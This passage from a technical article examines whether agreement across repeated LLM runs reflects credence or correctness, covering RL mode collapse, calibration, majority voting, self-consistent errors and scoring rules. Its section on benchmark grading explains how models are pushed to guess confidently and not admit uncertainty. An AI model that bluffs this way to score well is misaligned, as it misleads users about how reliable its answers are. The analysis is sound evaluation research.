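$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}.$$

The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus $(2q-1)/\beta$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for any two outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the underlying result step by step.

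If the starting model is calibrated, $p_0$ equals $q$, and the formula gives these rates of yes:

| Chance that yes is correct | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 56% | 88% |
| 60% | 65% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 99% | over 99.9% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a $\beta$ of 0.001 as commonly used, so even the last column shows a fairly strong penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that says yes in 90% of runs started from a chance of about 59%. If it says yes in 18 of 20 runs, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%, which corresponds to chances between 54% and 64%.

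This idealized formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the tester samples at a temperature of 1, and that the network can change its answers to one group of questions without affecting any others. If the network cannot reach the ideal distribution, a small $\beta$ may concentrate its outputs even further, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts without quantifying the effect. The starting model may also be badly calibrated. If it said yes only 20% of the time when yes was correct 60% of the time, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise its yes rate to 65%, which would still partly reflect its original bias toward no. If a model reasons before answering, the formula applies to its final answers only when the reasoning does not help it tell the questions apart, and the reasoning often will help. The formula is therefore unsuitable for converting a real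 model's agreement rate into a credence, but it shows why the two can differ widely.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) contained an early sign of such a change. Kalai and colleagues reprint its plots, which compare the probabilities the model gave to options A to D with how often those options were correct. The probabilities matched these frequencies closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

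*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps narrow down the cause by comparing three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The first had only next-token training. The second had also learned to imitate example answers, with the same kind of penalty. The third had both kinds of training plus direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The first two were better calibrated than the third. This fits the derivation, since only the third version had training that does not reward matching, though the comparison covers a single family of models.

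Other results are more mixed. In *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), which tested models that take images as well as text, fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it worsened. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. GPT-4's close match is weak evidence about its decision rule, because a maximizer whose likelier option is right 96% of the time puts 100% on it and is off by only four points. The two rules differ most clearly on questions where the model has a 60% or 70% chance of being right.

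### Why guessing pays

Benchmark grading, like post-training, creates pressure towards a definite answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use it. A model that always guesses will outscore one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer the model that guesses. This argument does not measure how far these incentives have changed any particular model.

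A model that is guessing at an open-ended question can give a different answer each time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a model with a slight preference for one of them can make the same guess every time.

They propose that tests state a confidence target $t$. The test-taker should answer only if more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 9 points when $t$ is 90%. With a credence of $c$, the expected score for answering is

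$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. If a model follows this rule, each reply discloses whether its credence is above the target, and a tester can narrow down the credence by changing the target. Some training methods build a similar idea into the reward, so that calibrated confidence pays.

### Working back from decisions to a credence

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models adjust their decisions to a threshold. They took 500 cases from each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players in the game Werewolf who might secretly be a werewolf, and survey experiments in which one condition might have a higher average outcome than the other. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case at a temperature of 1, reasoning before every answer.

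Three prompts asked how likely the fact was: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. One prompt asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve combined four thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%) with three ways of describing them. For a threshold of 10%, the descriptions were:

- Probability: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
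- Costs: failing to screen a patient with the disease is nine times as costly as screening one without it.
- Bet: accepting gains nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

These are equivalent for anyone who maximizes the expected result. The bet, for example, is worth $9c - (1-c)$ points on average, which is positive when $c$ is above 10%.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, underlies all 16 answers. Reported probabilities scatter around this number, and each decision depends on it through the equation with $a$ and $b$ given earlier. After fitting $a$ and $b$ for a prompt, they could calculate the degree of belief at which the model was equally likely to choose either option, which has log-odds $-a/b$. If the model follows the instruction, this inferred threshold should equal the one in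 the prompt.

Of the three models whose thresholds are shown, GPT-5.6 Terra had thresholds closest to the instructed ones, followed by Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models' thresholds also varied with how the decision was described. Their credence thresholds were often higher for accepting a bet than for making an equivalent decision, which might be a kind of risk aversion. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

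Smolin and Wilder also used the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, and vice versa. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the best models, the single numerical report accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Asking such a model for a number is therefore a good way to predict what it will decide. This doesn't show that the number is accurate, because the inferred credence is on the scale of the model's own reports.

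The stronger models' chance of saying yes also jumped more sharply from low to high near the threshold, while in weaker models it rose gradually and noisily. Repeating a prompt therefore reveals less about a stronger model's credence. Suppose a strong model assigns a patient a 15% chance of kidney disease, and the prompt sets the threshold for screening at 10%. The model will recommend screening in nearly every run, and the tester will record "yes, 100%", although by the model's own estimate the patient is probably healthy. At the other thresholds, the model will say yes at 5% and no at 20% and 33.3%. Together, the four answers place its credence between 10% and 20%, which 20 runs of one prompt could not do.

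A model that always picks the likelier option can still split its answers if its credence differs from run to run. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five reasoning texts for each of 30 cases per area, then asked for a probability five times after each text. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities for a case came from differences between the reasoning texts. If such a model's credence in yes is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it will be above 50% in 90% of runs. The tester will then record "yes, 90%", which is how often the reasoning favoured yes, however slightly.

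### Token probabilities have the same problem

With an open model, a tester can read the token probabilities instead of counting answers, but these also depend on what kind of continuation the text calls for. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues gave the same information in two forms to ten open models, chosen to reflect the state of the art in late 2025. One form, which they call explicit reasoning, was a multiple-choice question about a probability. For the other, which they call implicit reasoning, they ended the text just before the outcome and read the probabilities of the possible next words.

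In one example, Llama 3.3 70B received statistics about hospital workers which imply that a worker named Sam has about an 11% chance of anxiety and a 15% chance of burnout. Asked how likely Sam was to have anxiety, the model put 99.96% probability on the correct option. But it put 99.08% on "anxiety" when it had to complete a sentence about what Sam was most likely to suffer from, although burnout was more likely.

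The sentence has to be completed with the most likely condition, so a model that always picks the most likely option should put nearly all the probability on one word. Sam's chance of having anxiety is 11%, but the 99% on "anxiety" need not be the model's credence in that diagnosis, and doesn't by itself show overconfidence about Sam. The model's error was to choose "anxiety" over "burnout".

Some of the other texts described random events, where the model's probabilities should match those of the event. Llama 3.3 70B's did so almost perfectly for a single roll of a fair die. But when the text mentioned an earlier roll, the model's probabilities for the next one shifted towards or away from the earlier result, although the rolls were independent. Mondal and colleagues found similar patterns in the other models. A close match in one text therefore doesn't guarantee a match in a slightly longer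 one.

### When an agreement rate could equal a credence

The best case for treating an answer's frequency as a credence is a base model, which has had only next-token training, answering without reasoning at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded from sampling. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that base models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, are well calibrated over the meanings of their sampled answers when they do not reason first. Answers that such a model gives in 60% of runs are right about 60% of the time. Calling this 60% a credence still assumes that the model has credences and that the wording and order of the options have little effect. Most people who run yes/no tests, however, use post-trained models, many of which reason before they answer.

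A post-trained model could deliberately match its rate of yes answers to its credence. It would settle on a credence, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and say yes if the number was below the credence. Foster's results with the random-number tool suggest that current models could do this well. Their average error over the nine stated probabilities was between about 1 and 3 percentage points, roughly what chance alone would produce. But a tester who can get a model to do this could ask for the credence once instead of running the question 20 times.

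A model can also produce the right proportion by filling a quota. In another version of the experiment, Foster showed the models their own earlier choices. When told to choose a letter with probability 1/3, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. With independent draws, this would happen in about 12 of the 48. A tester who repeats a question within one conversation might therefore get a share of yeses that looks like a credence because the model is adjusting its answers to fit the earlier ones.

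Agreement and credence are also close when the credence is very high. A model with a credence of 99.9% will answer yes in nearly every run, whether it matches or maximizes. But high agreement does not imply high credence, because a maximizer with a stable credence of 60% also answers yes 20 times out of 20.

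## Whether repeated answers are more often correct

An agreement rate can be a poor measure of a model's credence and still help to pick out correct answers. People who use it this way usually rely on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. A model that is unsure of an answer gives different answers in different runs.
2. This model gave the same answer in nearly every run.
3. So this model is sure.
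4. When a model is sure, it is usually right.
5. So this answer is probably right.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives a shorter version of this argument as the logic behind majority voting. The first premise, that an unsure model varies its answers, is false of maximizers, which can be unsure and still always give the same answer. The second, that the model's answers don't vary, is less certain than it seems, because a model that gives 20 identical answers may still give a different one in further runs.

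Someone who defends the use of agreement could accept both points and stop claiming that it shows what the model is sure of. They could still claim that answers with high agreement are right more often than other answers, and often enough to rely on, which anyone with an answer key can test.

### What more runs can settle

As the number of runs grows, the majority settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give, correct or not. The model in the earlier example says yes with a probability of 60%. If yes is correct, a majority vote over 101 runs raises its chance of being right from 60% to 98%. If no is correct, the same vote lowers that chance from 40% to 2%. The tester sees the same counts in both cases, so can't use them to tell which answer is correct.

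The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries that decide between two options by majority vote. If the jurors vote independently and each has the same chance of being right, above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. Repeated runs of a model look like such a jury, at least if the model is right more than half the time.

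But the theorem needs that chance to be above 50% on the question at hand, and a model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on 70% of a set of yes/no questions, and 5% of the time on the other 30%, perhaps because those touch on popular misconceptions. Its average accuracy is

$$0.7 \cdot 0.95 + 0.3 \cdot 0.05 = 0.68.$$

A majority of 21 runs is right 70% of the time, and so is a majority of 101, because the majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second. If each run had a 68% chance of being right on every question, we would expect a majority of 21 runs to be right 96% of the time and a majority of 101 practically always.

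Unanimity doesn't help either. The chance that $n$ identical answers are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid n \text{ identical}) = \frac{0.7 \cdot 0.95^n + 0.3 \cdot 0.05^n}{0.95^n + 0.05^n},$$

which is 68% for one run, 69.9% for two and 70.0% for any larger number. A thousand identical answers would almost never occur, but if they did, they would still be right only 70% of the time. So would a result of 18 to 2.

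The runs are independent for any given question. But because they all answer the same question, if we pick a question at random and the first run is wrong, the second will probably be wrong too. The correlation between the two runs' correctness is 0.78 here.

Agreement is far more useful when a model's errors vary from run to run than when they repeat. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on the difficult 30% of questions, instead of 5%. Each draw on these questions then has a 60% chance of being wrong, so a batch of ten gives the same wrong answer every time in only 0.6% of cases. Across all questions, 99.6% of unanimous batches of ten are right.

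### When voting lowers accuracy

Some models' most likely answer is wrong on many questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, with at least 64 runs per question. On 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B, a vote over 64 runs was less likely to be right than a single run.

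Yet voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 20% of runs on six questions and in 55% of runs on four others. A single run is right 34% of the time on average. A vote over very many runs gets the six questions wrong and the four right, for an accuracy of 40%.

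On the six questions, voting only removes lucky correct answers, since random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. The harm to the average score is therefore smaller than "voting hurts most questions" suggests. The problem is more serious for someone who reads agreement as confidence, because the majority answer on those six questions becomes more likely to be wrong as the number of runs grows.

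The tester can't spot these cases by looking for low confidence in the chosen letter. Bahuguna measured the gap between the log-probability of the letter Qwen chose and that of the next-best letter. In runs that disagreed with the majority, the median gap was at least 20.4. A gap of that size means odds of around 700 million to one in favour of the minority answer. Qwen had written out its reasoning before choosing a letter in each run, and by then the answer was practically settled.

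### How informative agreement is on hard questions

Majority voting became popular through self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and others introduced in 2022. The model writes several reasoning texts, and the program returns the most common final answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially outperformed the usual practice of always taking the most likely next token. The method works well when different ways of reasoning correctly lead to the same answer and mistakes lead to different ones. On a problem with a thousand possible answers, the correct one can win with 30% of the runs if no wrong answer gets more than a few percent.

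Ding's audit is a large test of how well agreement measures confidence. In it, 53 students on a graduate computer science course each put questions to OpenAI models under two conditions, at a temperature of 1, and their question sets overlapped. The science questions came from GPQA Diamond and the mathematics problems from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement correlated positively with correctness, and the correlation held when Ding resampled the data by student or by question.

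The following figures are for GPQA Diamond. The last column follows from the other columns and each model's overall accuracy, so it is approximate.

| Model | Results with agreement of at least 80% | Majority right in those results | Majority right in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | about 30% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 64% | about 32% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 72% | about 38% |
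| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 52% | about 35% |

In every row, the majority answer is more often right when agreement is high. With gpt-4.1-mini told to reason, it was right 72% of the time when agreement was high and 38% of the time otherwise. High agreement adds little information with gpt-4.1, whose majority answer was right on 52% of high-agreement results and 48% of all results. The difference is small because gpt-4.1 agreed with itself on most questions, whether or not it was right.

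The larger model's average agreement was 89%, compared with 82% for gpt-4.1-mini, but it was no more accurate. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model had answered, so Ding repeated the comparison with one prompt and known versions, using 48 questions and 20 runs each. The average agreement rates were the same as before, and each model's majority answer was correct 48% of the time.

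Three Claude models showed a similar pattern on the same 48 questions, with ten runs each. Opus 4.7, the largest, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5 at the same level of agreement. Opus was less accurate overall than Sonnet (58% against 63%), but that is a difference of only two or three questions. Ding could not control the temperature and calls this check exploratory. The results give some reason to distrust high agreement from a strong model on very hard questions, but they are weak evidence that agreement generally becomes less reliable as models improve.

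Bahuguna's small models were often wrong even on the questions where their repeated answers agreed most. Qwen's majority answer was right on 52.5% of those questions and Llama's on 28.6%. Llama's accuracy there was close to guessing, and lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least.

All of these figures come from tests on which the models made many errors. The error rate among high-agreement answers depends heavily on the overall error rate. A model that gets 98% of a set of questions right will be right on most of its high-agreement answers, even if agreement doesn't help identify the errors.

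Agreement is better supported as a way to save computation. A rule that stops sampling once the answers agree only has to predict the result of the full vote, and repeated answers are direct evidence of that result. In Ding's simulation of such a rule, the saving reached 82% of the runs for gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning. Bahuguna tried a version that takes eight runs, accepts the most common answer if at least six give it, and otherwise votes over 64 runs. For Qwen, it used about 40 runs per question on average and was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the full vote.

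Deciding which questions to pass on to a stronger model is harder. Ding simulated a system that accepted high-agreement answers from a cheap model and sent the other questions to a more expensive one. At its best, the system answered 36% of questions correctly across both tests, compared with 34% for a system that chose at random which questions to pass on. Using gpt-4.1-mini for every question would have given 40%.

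### Wrong answers that repeat

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives in every run. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) look for such errors by generating 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5 and one at 0. An error counts as self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and equivalent in meaning. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other.

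The test covered nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and used science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating the questions would therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

A consistent answer from a larger model can be more trustworthy even if self-consistent errors don't become rarer, because larger models also consistently answer more questions correctly. For example, if self-consistent errors stay at 10% of questions while consistent correct answers rise from 50% to 80%, the share of consistent answers that are wrong falls from 17% to 11%.

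The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature. A model that has two possible one-token answers and picks the wrong one 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 would pick it 98.8% of the time at 0.5. The chance of 15 identical wrong answers would rise from 21% to 83%, although the model is the same.

Tan and colleagues then tried to detect the errors automatically, comparing methods by AUROC. This is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method based on how much the answers vary had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The drop was inevitable, because the answers in self-consistent errors don't vary.

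Self-consistent errors were harder to detect with a probe, a small network trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations. When the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of question, its scores fell from between 0.86 and 0.96 for other errors to between 0.75 and 0.86 for self-consistent ones. The activations still contain some evidence of error that is missing from the repeated answers.

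Why would a model repeat a wrong answer so reliably? The simplest explanation is that it has a strong fixed preference for that answer, and each run is an independent draw. Zhang and colleagues tested how far this goes. They took batches of runs on the same question and used the other batches to estimate how often the model picked each option. Then they simulated new batches by drawing independently with those probabilities, and compared

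$$\varphi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated batches with a wrong majority}}{\text{average agreement in real batches with a wrong majority}}.$$

If $\varphi$ is 1, fixed preferences account for all of the agreement on wrong answers. If agreement were 90% in real wrong batches and 72% in simulated ones, $\varphi$ would be 0.8, and the rest of the agreement would need another explanation.

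On Ding's data, $\varphi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 for the science questions and between 0.59 and 0.78 for the mathematics problems. These values could be below 1 simply because preferences shift from one batch to another, which is plausible when each student has written a different prompt. A simulation that allowed for such shifts more than closed the gap on the mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues also ran five open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, under one fixed procedure, and $\varphi$ was close to 1 on both tests for every model. The two datasets differ in models and procedure, so comparing them can't show which of these produced the gap. The comparison also doesn't show where the preferences come from. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data, or biases from later training, but they didn't test either.

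### What reasoning does to errors

Reasoning before answering makes a model right more often, but it may also make the remaining errors more alike. This is hard to study by comparing reasoning models with other models, because they differ in many other ways. Althoubi avoided the problem with Qwen3, which uses the same weights (the numbers learned in training) to answer with or without reasoning. The 8B and 32B versions answered each of 1,171 problems from five tests eight times with reasoning and eight times without.

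To measure how alike the errors were, the study calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs that got the problem wrong and $n_a$ is the number of runs that gave the wrong answer $a$. If five of eight runs are wrong and four of those five give the same answer, the result is $(4 \cdot 3)/(5 \cdot 4) = 0.6$.

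This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten combinations of test and model size, with a median increase of 0.13. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8B model. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model.

Part of this increase might have come from a change in which problems produced errors, since the models solve many problems outright when they use reasoning. But the increase was nearly as large, 0.12, on problems where both modes had at least two wrong answers. The ten comparisons all come from one model family, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons. A comparison of eight models from four families on MATH-500 gave a result in the same direction.

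Reasoning didn't make majority voting less useful, although Althoubi had expected it to. Voting over eight runs closed about a quarter of the gap between single-run accuracy and a perfect score on MATH-500, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the runs were right, from 37% to 14% on average, which left fewer problems where repeated errors could win the vote.

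Yes/no questions are less favourable to voting than most of these tests. There is only one wrong answer, so any two wrong runs agree and the chance above is always 1. Wrong votes can't be split among several answers, so the correct answer needs more than half of the runs to win. Ding's correlations were stronger on the mathematics problems (0.31 to 0.59) than on the four-option questions (0.20 to 0.38), which fits this explanation, although the two tests also differ in other ways. A tester deciding how far to trust "yes, 90%" therefore has reason to be wary of success rates from open-ended tests.

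### When several answers are correct

Low agreement can also mislead. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe two questions that a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 runs each. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and all 18 correct runs name acetaminophen, so agreement is 90%. The other asks for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of the correct runs, six name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen, so agreement is 30% for acetaminophen and only 60% for ibuprofen, the majority answer.

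Wang and colleagues built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers increased from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62%, while its average agreement score fell from 51% to 36%. Someone who mixed these questions and accepted only high-agreement answers would reject many of the answers most likely to be right. The fall in agreement was nearly three times as large for the 70B model as for the 8B model in the same family. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model has learned more of the correct answers and so alternates between more of them.

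Turning the question into a yes/no question about one answer mostly avoids the problem. When the model judged whether its own answer was true, the share of sampled judgements that were "true" fell only from 79% to 76%. The judgements were stable but much too favourable, because both figures were far above the model's accuracy, especially on questions with one correct answer.

An ambiguous yes/no question can bring the problem back. Suppose a bridge opened to pedestrians in 1899 and to trains in 1901, and the tester asks whether it opened before 1900. A model that can give both dates correctly might base its answer on the pedestrian opening in half of its runs and on the train opening in the other half. It would then answer yes 50% of the time, even though each answer was correct for the opening it was based on.

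### Agreement between different models

Asking several models the same question can help catch self-consistent errors, since a second model may not share the first one's errors. On yes/no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so how much their agreement shows depends on how often they err on the same questions. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so 98.8% of their shared answers are right. If half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, both are right on 85% and both are wrong on 5%, and the figure drops to 94.4%. If all the errors coincide, it is 90%, the same as for either model alone.

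Tan and colleagues found little overlap between different models' self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a second model's activations also helped their probe recognize these errors, raising its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions.

Ding's results look much less encouraging. Besides the overlap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, gpt-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, compared with about five expected from their preferences for certain letters. It matched Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of the 12 that both got wrong, compared with about three expected, a difference that chance could explain. All four models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Kim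 and others of more than 350 models, in which models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly, and their questions had many possible wrong answers. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had three wrong options. Difficulty probably matters too, since a much larger model can correct a smaller one's mistakes about school science more easily than two models can correct each other on graduate-level questions.

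Recent models can share errors even when they make few. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports that GPT-5.1 missed 5 of 233 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 8 and Gemini 3 Pro missed 9. The paper concludes that their error patterns diverge, but its significance tests suggest a large overlap. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the p-value is 0.375. If the paper used the exact version of the test, GPT-5.1 alone must have missed one question, Claude alone four, and both models another four.

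The two models therefore missed four of the same questions. If their errors were independent, they would share $5 \cdot 8/233$, or about 0.2, on average. The p-value for GPT-5.1 and Gemini also implies four shared errors, so all three models missed at least three of the same questions. Some of those questions may have been faulty. If the models also chose the same wrong options, their unanimous answers would be right 98% or 99% of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.1's 98% alone.

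Voting between models can still help. *Large language model enhanced public opinion monitoring for China’s portable energy market* used five Chinese models to label social media comments by topic and sentiment, and a vote among three of them did better than any single model. All five models agreed on the topics of only 33% of the comments, which left many disagreements for a vote to resolve.

A study of health claims found less benefit from voting. Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg had ten models label 108 claims as true, false or disputed, and published the results in *Scientific Reports*. According to Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, a Russian press account, they used two languages, four sets of instructions and several randomness settings, and collected about 90,000 labels. The three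 strongest models agreed on 90 of the claims, but their shared verdict differed from the medical experts' on 31% of those. A vote among the three was right 67.6% of the time, about as often as one stable model.

Most of these errors were wrong verdicts of "disputed", which a yes/no question doesn't allow. The models chose "disputed" in almost 60% of cases, although only 26% of the claims belonged in that category. For example, experts rated the claim that rosehip decoction raises blood sugar as false, but the models called it disputed because people might add sugar or honey. In Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*, another Russian press report, an outside commentator says that 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts were "disputed". Naked Science reports that when the models answered true or false, they were right 87% to 96% of the time. Their accuracy would probably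 be lower in a yes/no format, because they would also have to answer the difficult claims that they could avoid here by choosing "disputed".

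## What it means for yes/no answers to be calibrated

High-agreement answers can be right more often than other answers without being right as often as their agreement rate suggests. To check whether a score matches how often answers are right, we need a definition. Let $c$ be the probability that some score gives to yes. The score is calibrated on a set of yes/no questions if, for every value of $c$ that occurs in the set,

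$$P(\text{yes is true} \mid c) = c.$$

Among the questions with a score of 80%, for example, yes is true for 80% of them.

Calibration describes a set of answers rather than a single one. Suppose a model gives 80% to the claim that a certain bridge opened before 1900, and the bridge opened in 1910. The model could still be well calibrated, because one in five claims with a calibrated score of 80% is false. A tester needs about 250 questions with that score to estimate, within five percentage points, how often such claims are true.

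Calibration also depends on which questions are in the set. Suppose a model gives yes a score of 80% on each of 200 questions, 100 about bridges and 100 about popular misconceptions. If yes is true for 95 of the bridge questions and 65 of the misconception questions, the score is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, because yes is true for 160 of the 200 questions, or 80%. But the score is 15 points too low for the bridge questions and 15 points too high for the misconception questions.

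### Whether yes is true and whether the answer is right

The probability that yes is correct is different from the probability that the majority answer is correct. A batch of 20 answers with 18 yeses and a batch of 20 with 18 noes both have an agreement rate of 90%, but their scores for yes are 90% and 10%.

A score can be calibrated for the majority answer but miscalibrated for yes. Suppose a model answers each question 20 times, giving 18 yeses on each of 100 questions and 18 noes on each of another 100. Its majority answer is right on 82 questions in the first group and 98 in the second, perhaps because the model leans towards yes. Overall, the majority answer is right 90% of the time, which equals the agreement rate. But 90% is too high for the questions where the majority is yes and too low for those where it is no.

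If the scores for yes are calibrated, the model's confidence in its majority answers is calibrated too. For example, if yes is true for 90% of the questions with a score of 90% and 10% of those with a score of 10%, the majority answer is right 90% of the time in both groups. Many models lean towards one of the two words, so it makes sense to check the yeses and noes separately.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

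A reliability diagram shows calibration. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. With perfect calibration, all the points are on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

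$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have 95% confidence and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have 65% confidence and 28 are right. The accuracies are 80% and 70%, so the gaps are 15 and 5 points and the ECE is $0.6 \cdot 0.15 + 0.4 \cdot 0.05 = 0.11$.

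The ECE depends on where the tester sets the bin boundaries. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 71% confidence and gets 85 right, then gives another 100 with 79% confidence and gets 65 right. If one bin covers 70% to 80%, its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0. If the tester splits that bin at 75%, confidence and accuracy differ by 14 percentage points in each half, so the ECE is 0.14.

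Very small bins cause the opposite problem, making a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident on every question and each bin holds ten answers, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.07.

### Scoring rules

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to yes and the outcome, which is 1 if yes is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If yes is true for a fraction $q$ of the questions on which a model gives it the probability $c$, the average score on them is

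$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right is a penalty for miscalibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when $c$ equals $q$, and it is smallest when $q$ is near 0 or 1. The score is lowest when $c = q$, so an answerer who wants a low score should report the probability it actually holds. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

The log score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the same penalty that developers use in next-token training. It penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. The log penalty is 4.6 for a mistake made with 99% confidence and 6.9 for one made with 99.9%, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

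Suppose yes is the correct answer to 70% of a set of questions. The table compares three ways of giving probabilities. AUROC here measures how well the probabilities rank questions where yes is correct above those where it isn't, with ties counting as half.

| Probability given to yes | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
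| 100% on every question | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.50 |
| 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, both calibrated | 0 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The second row shows the result when a tester treats a maximizer's agreement rate as a probability. Replacing each 100% with 70% would lower the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.21, and recalibration methods do roughly this.

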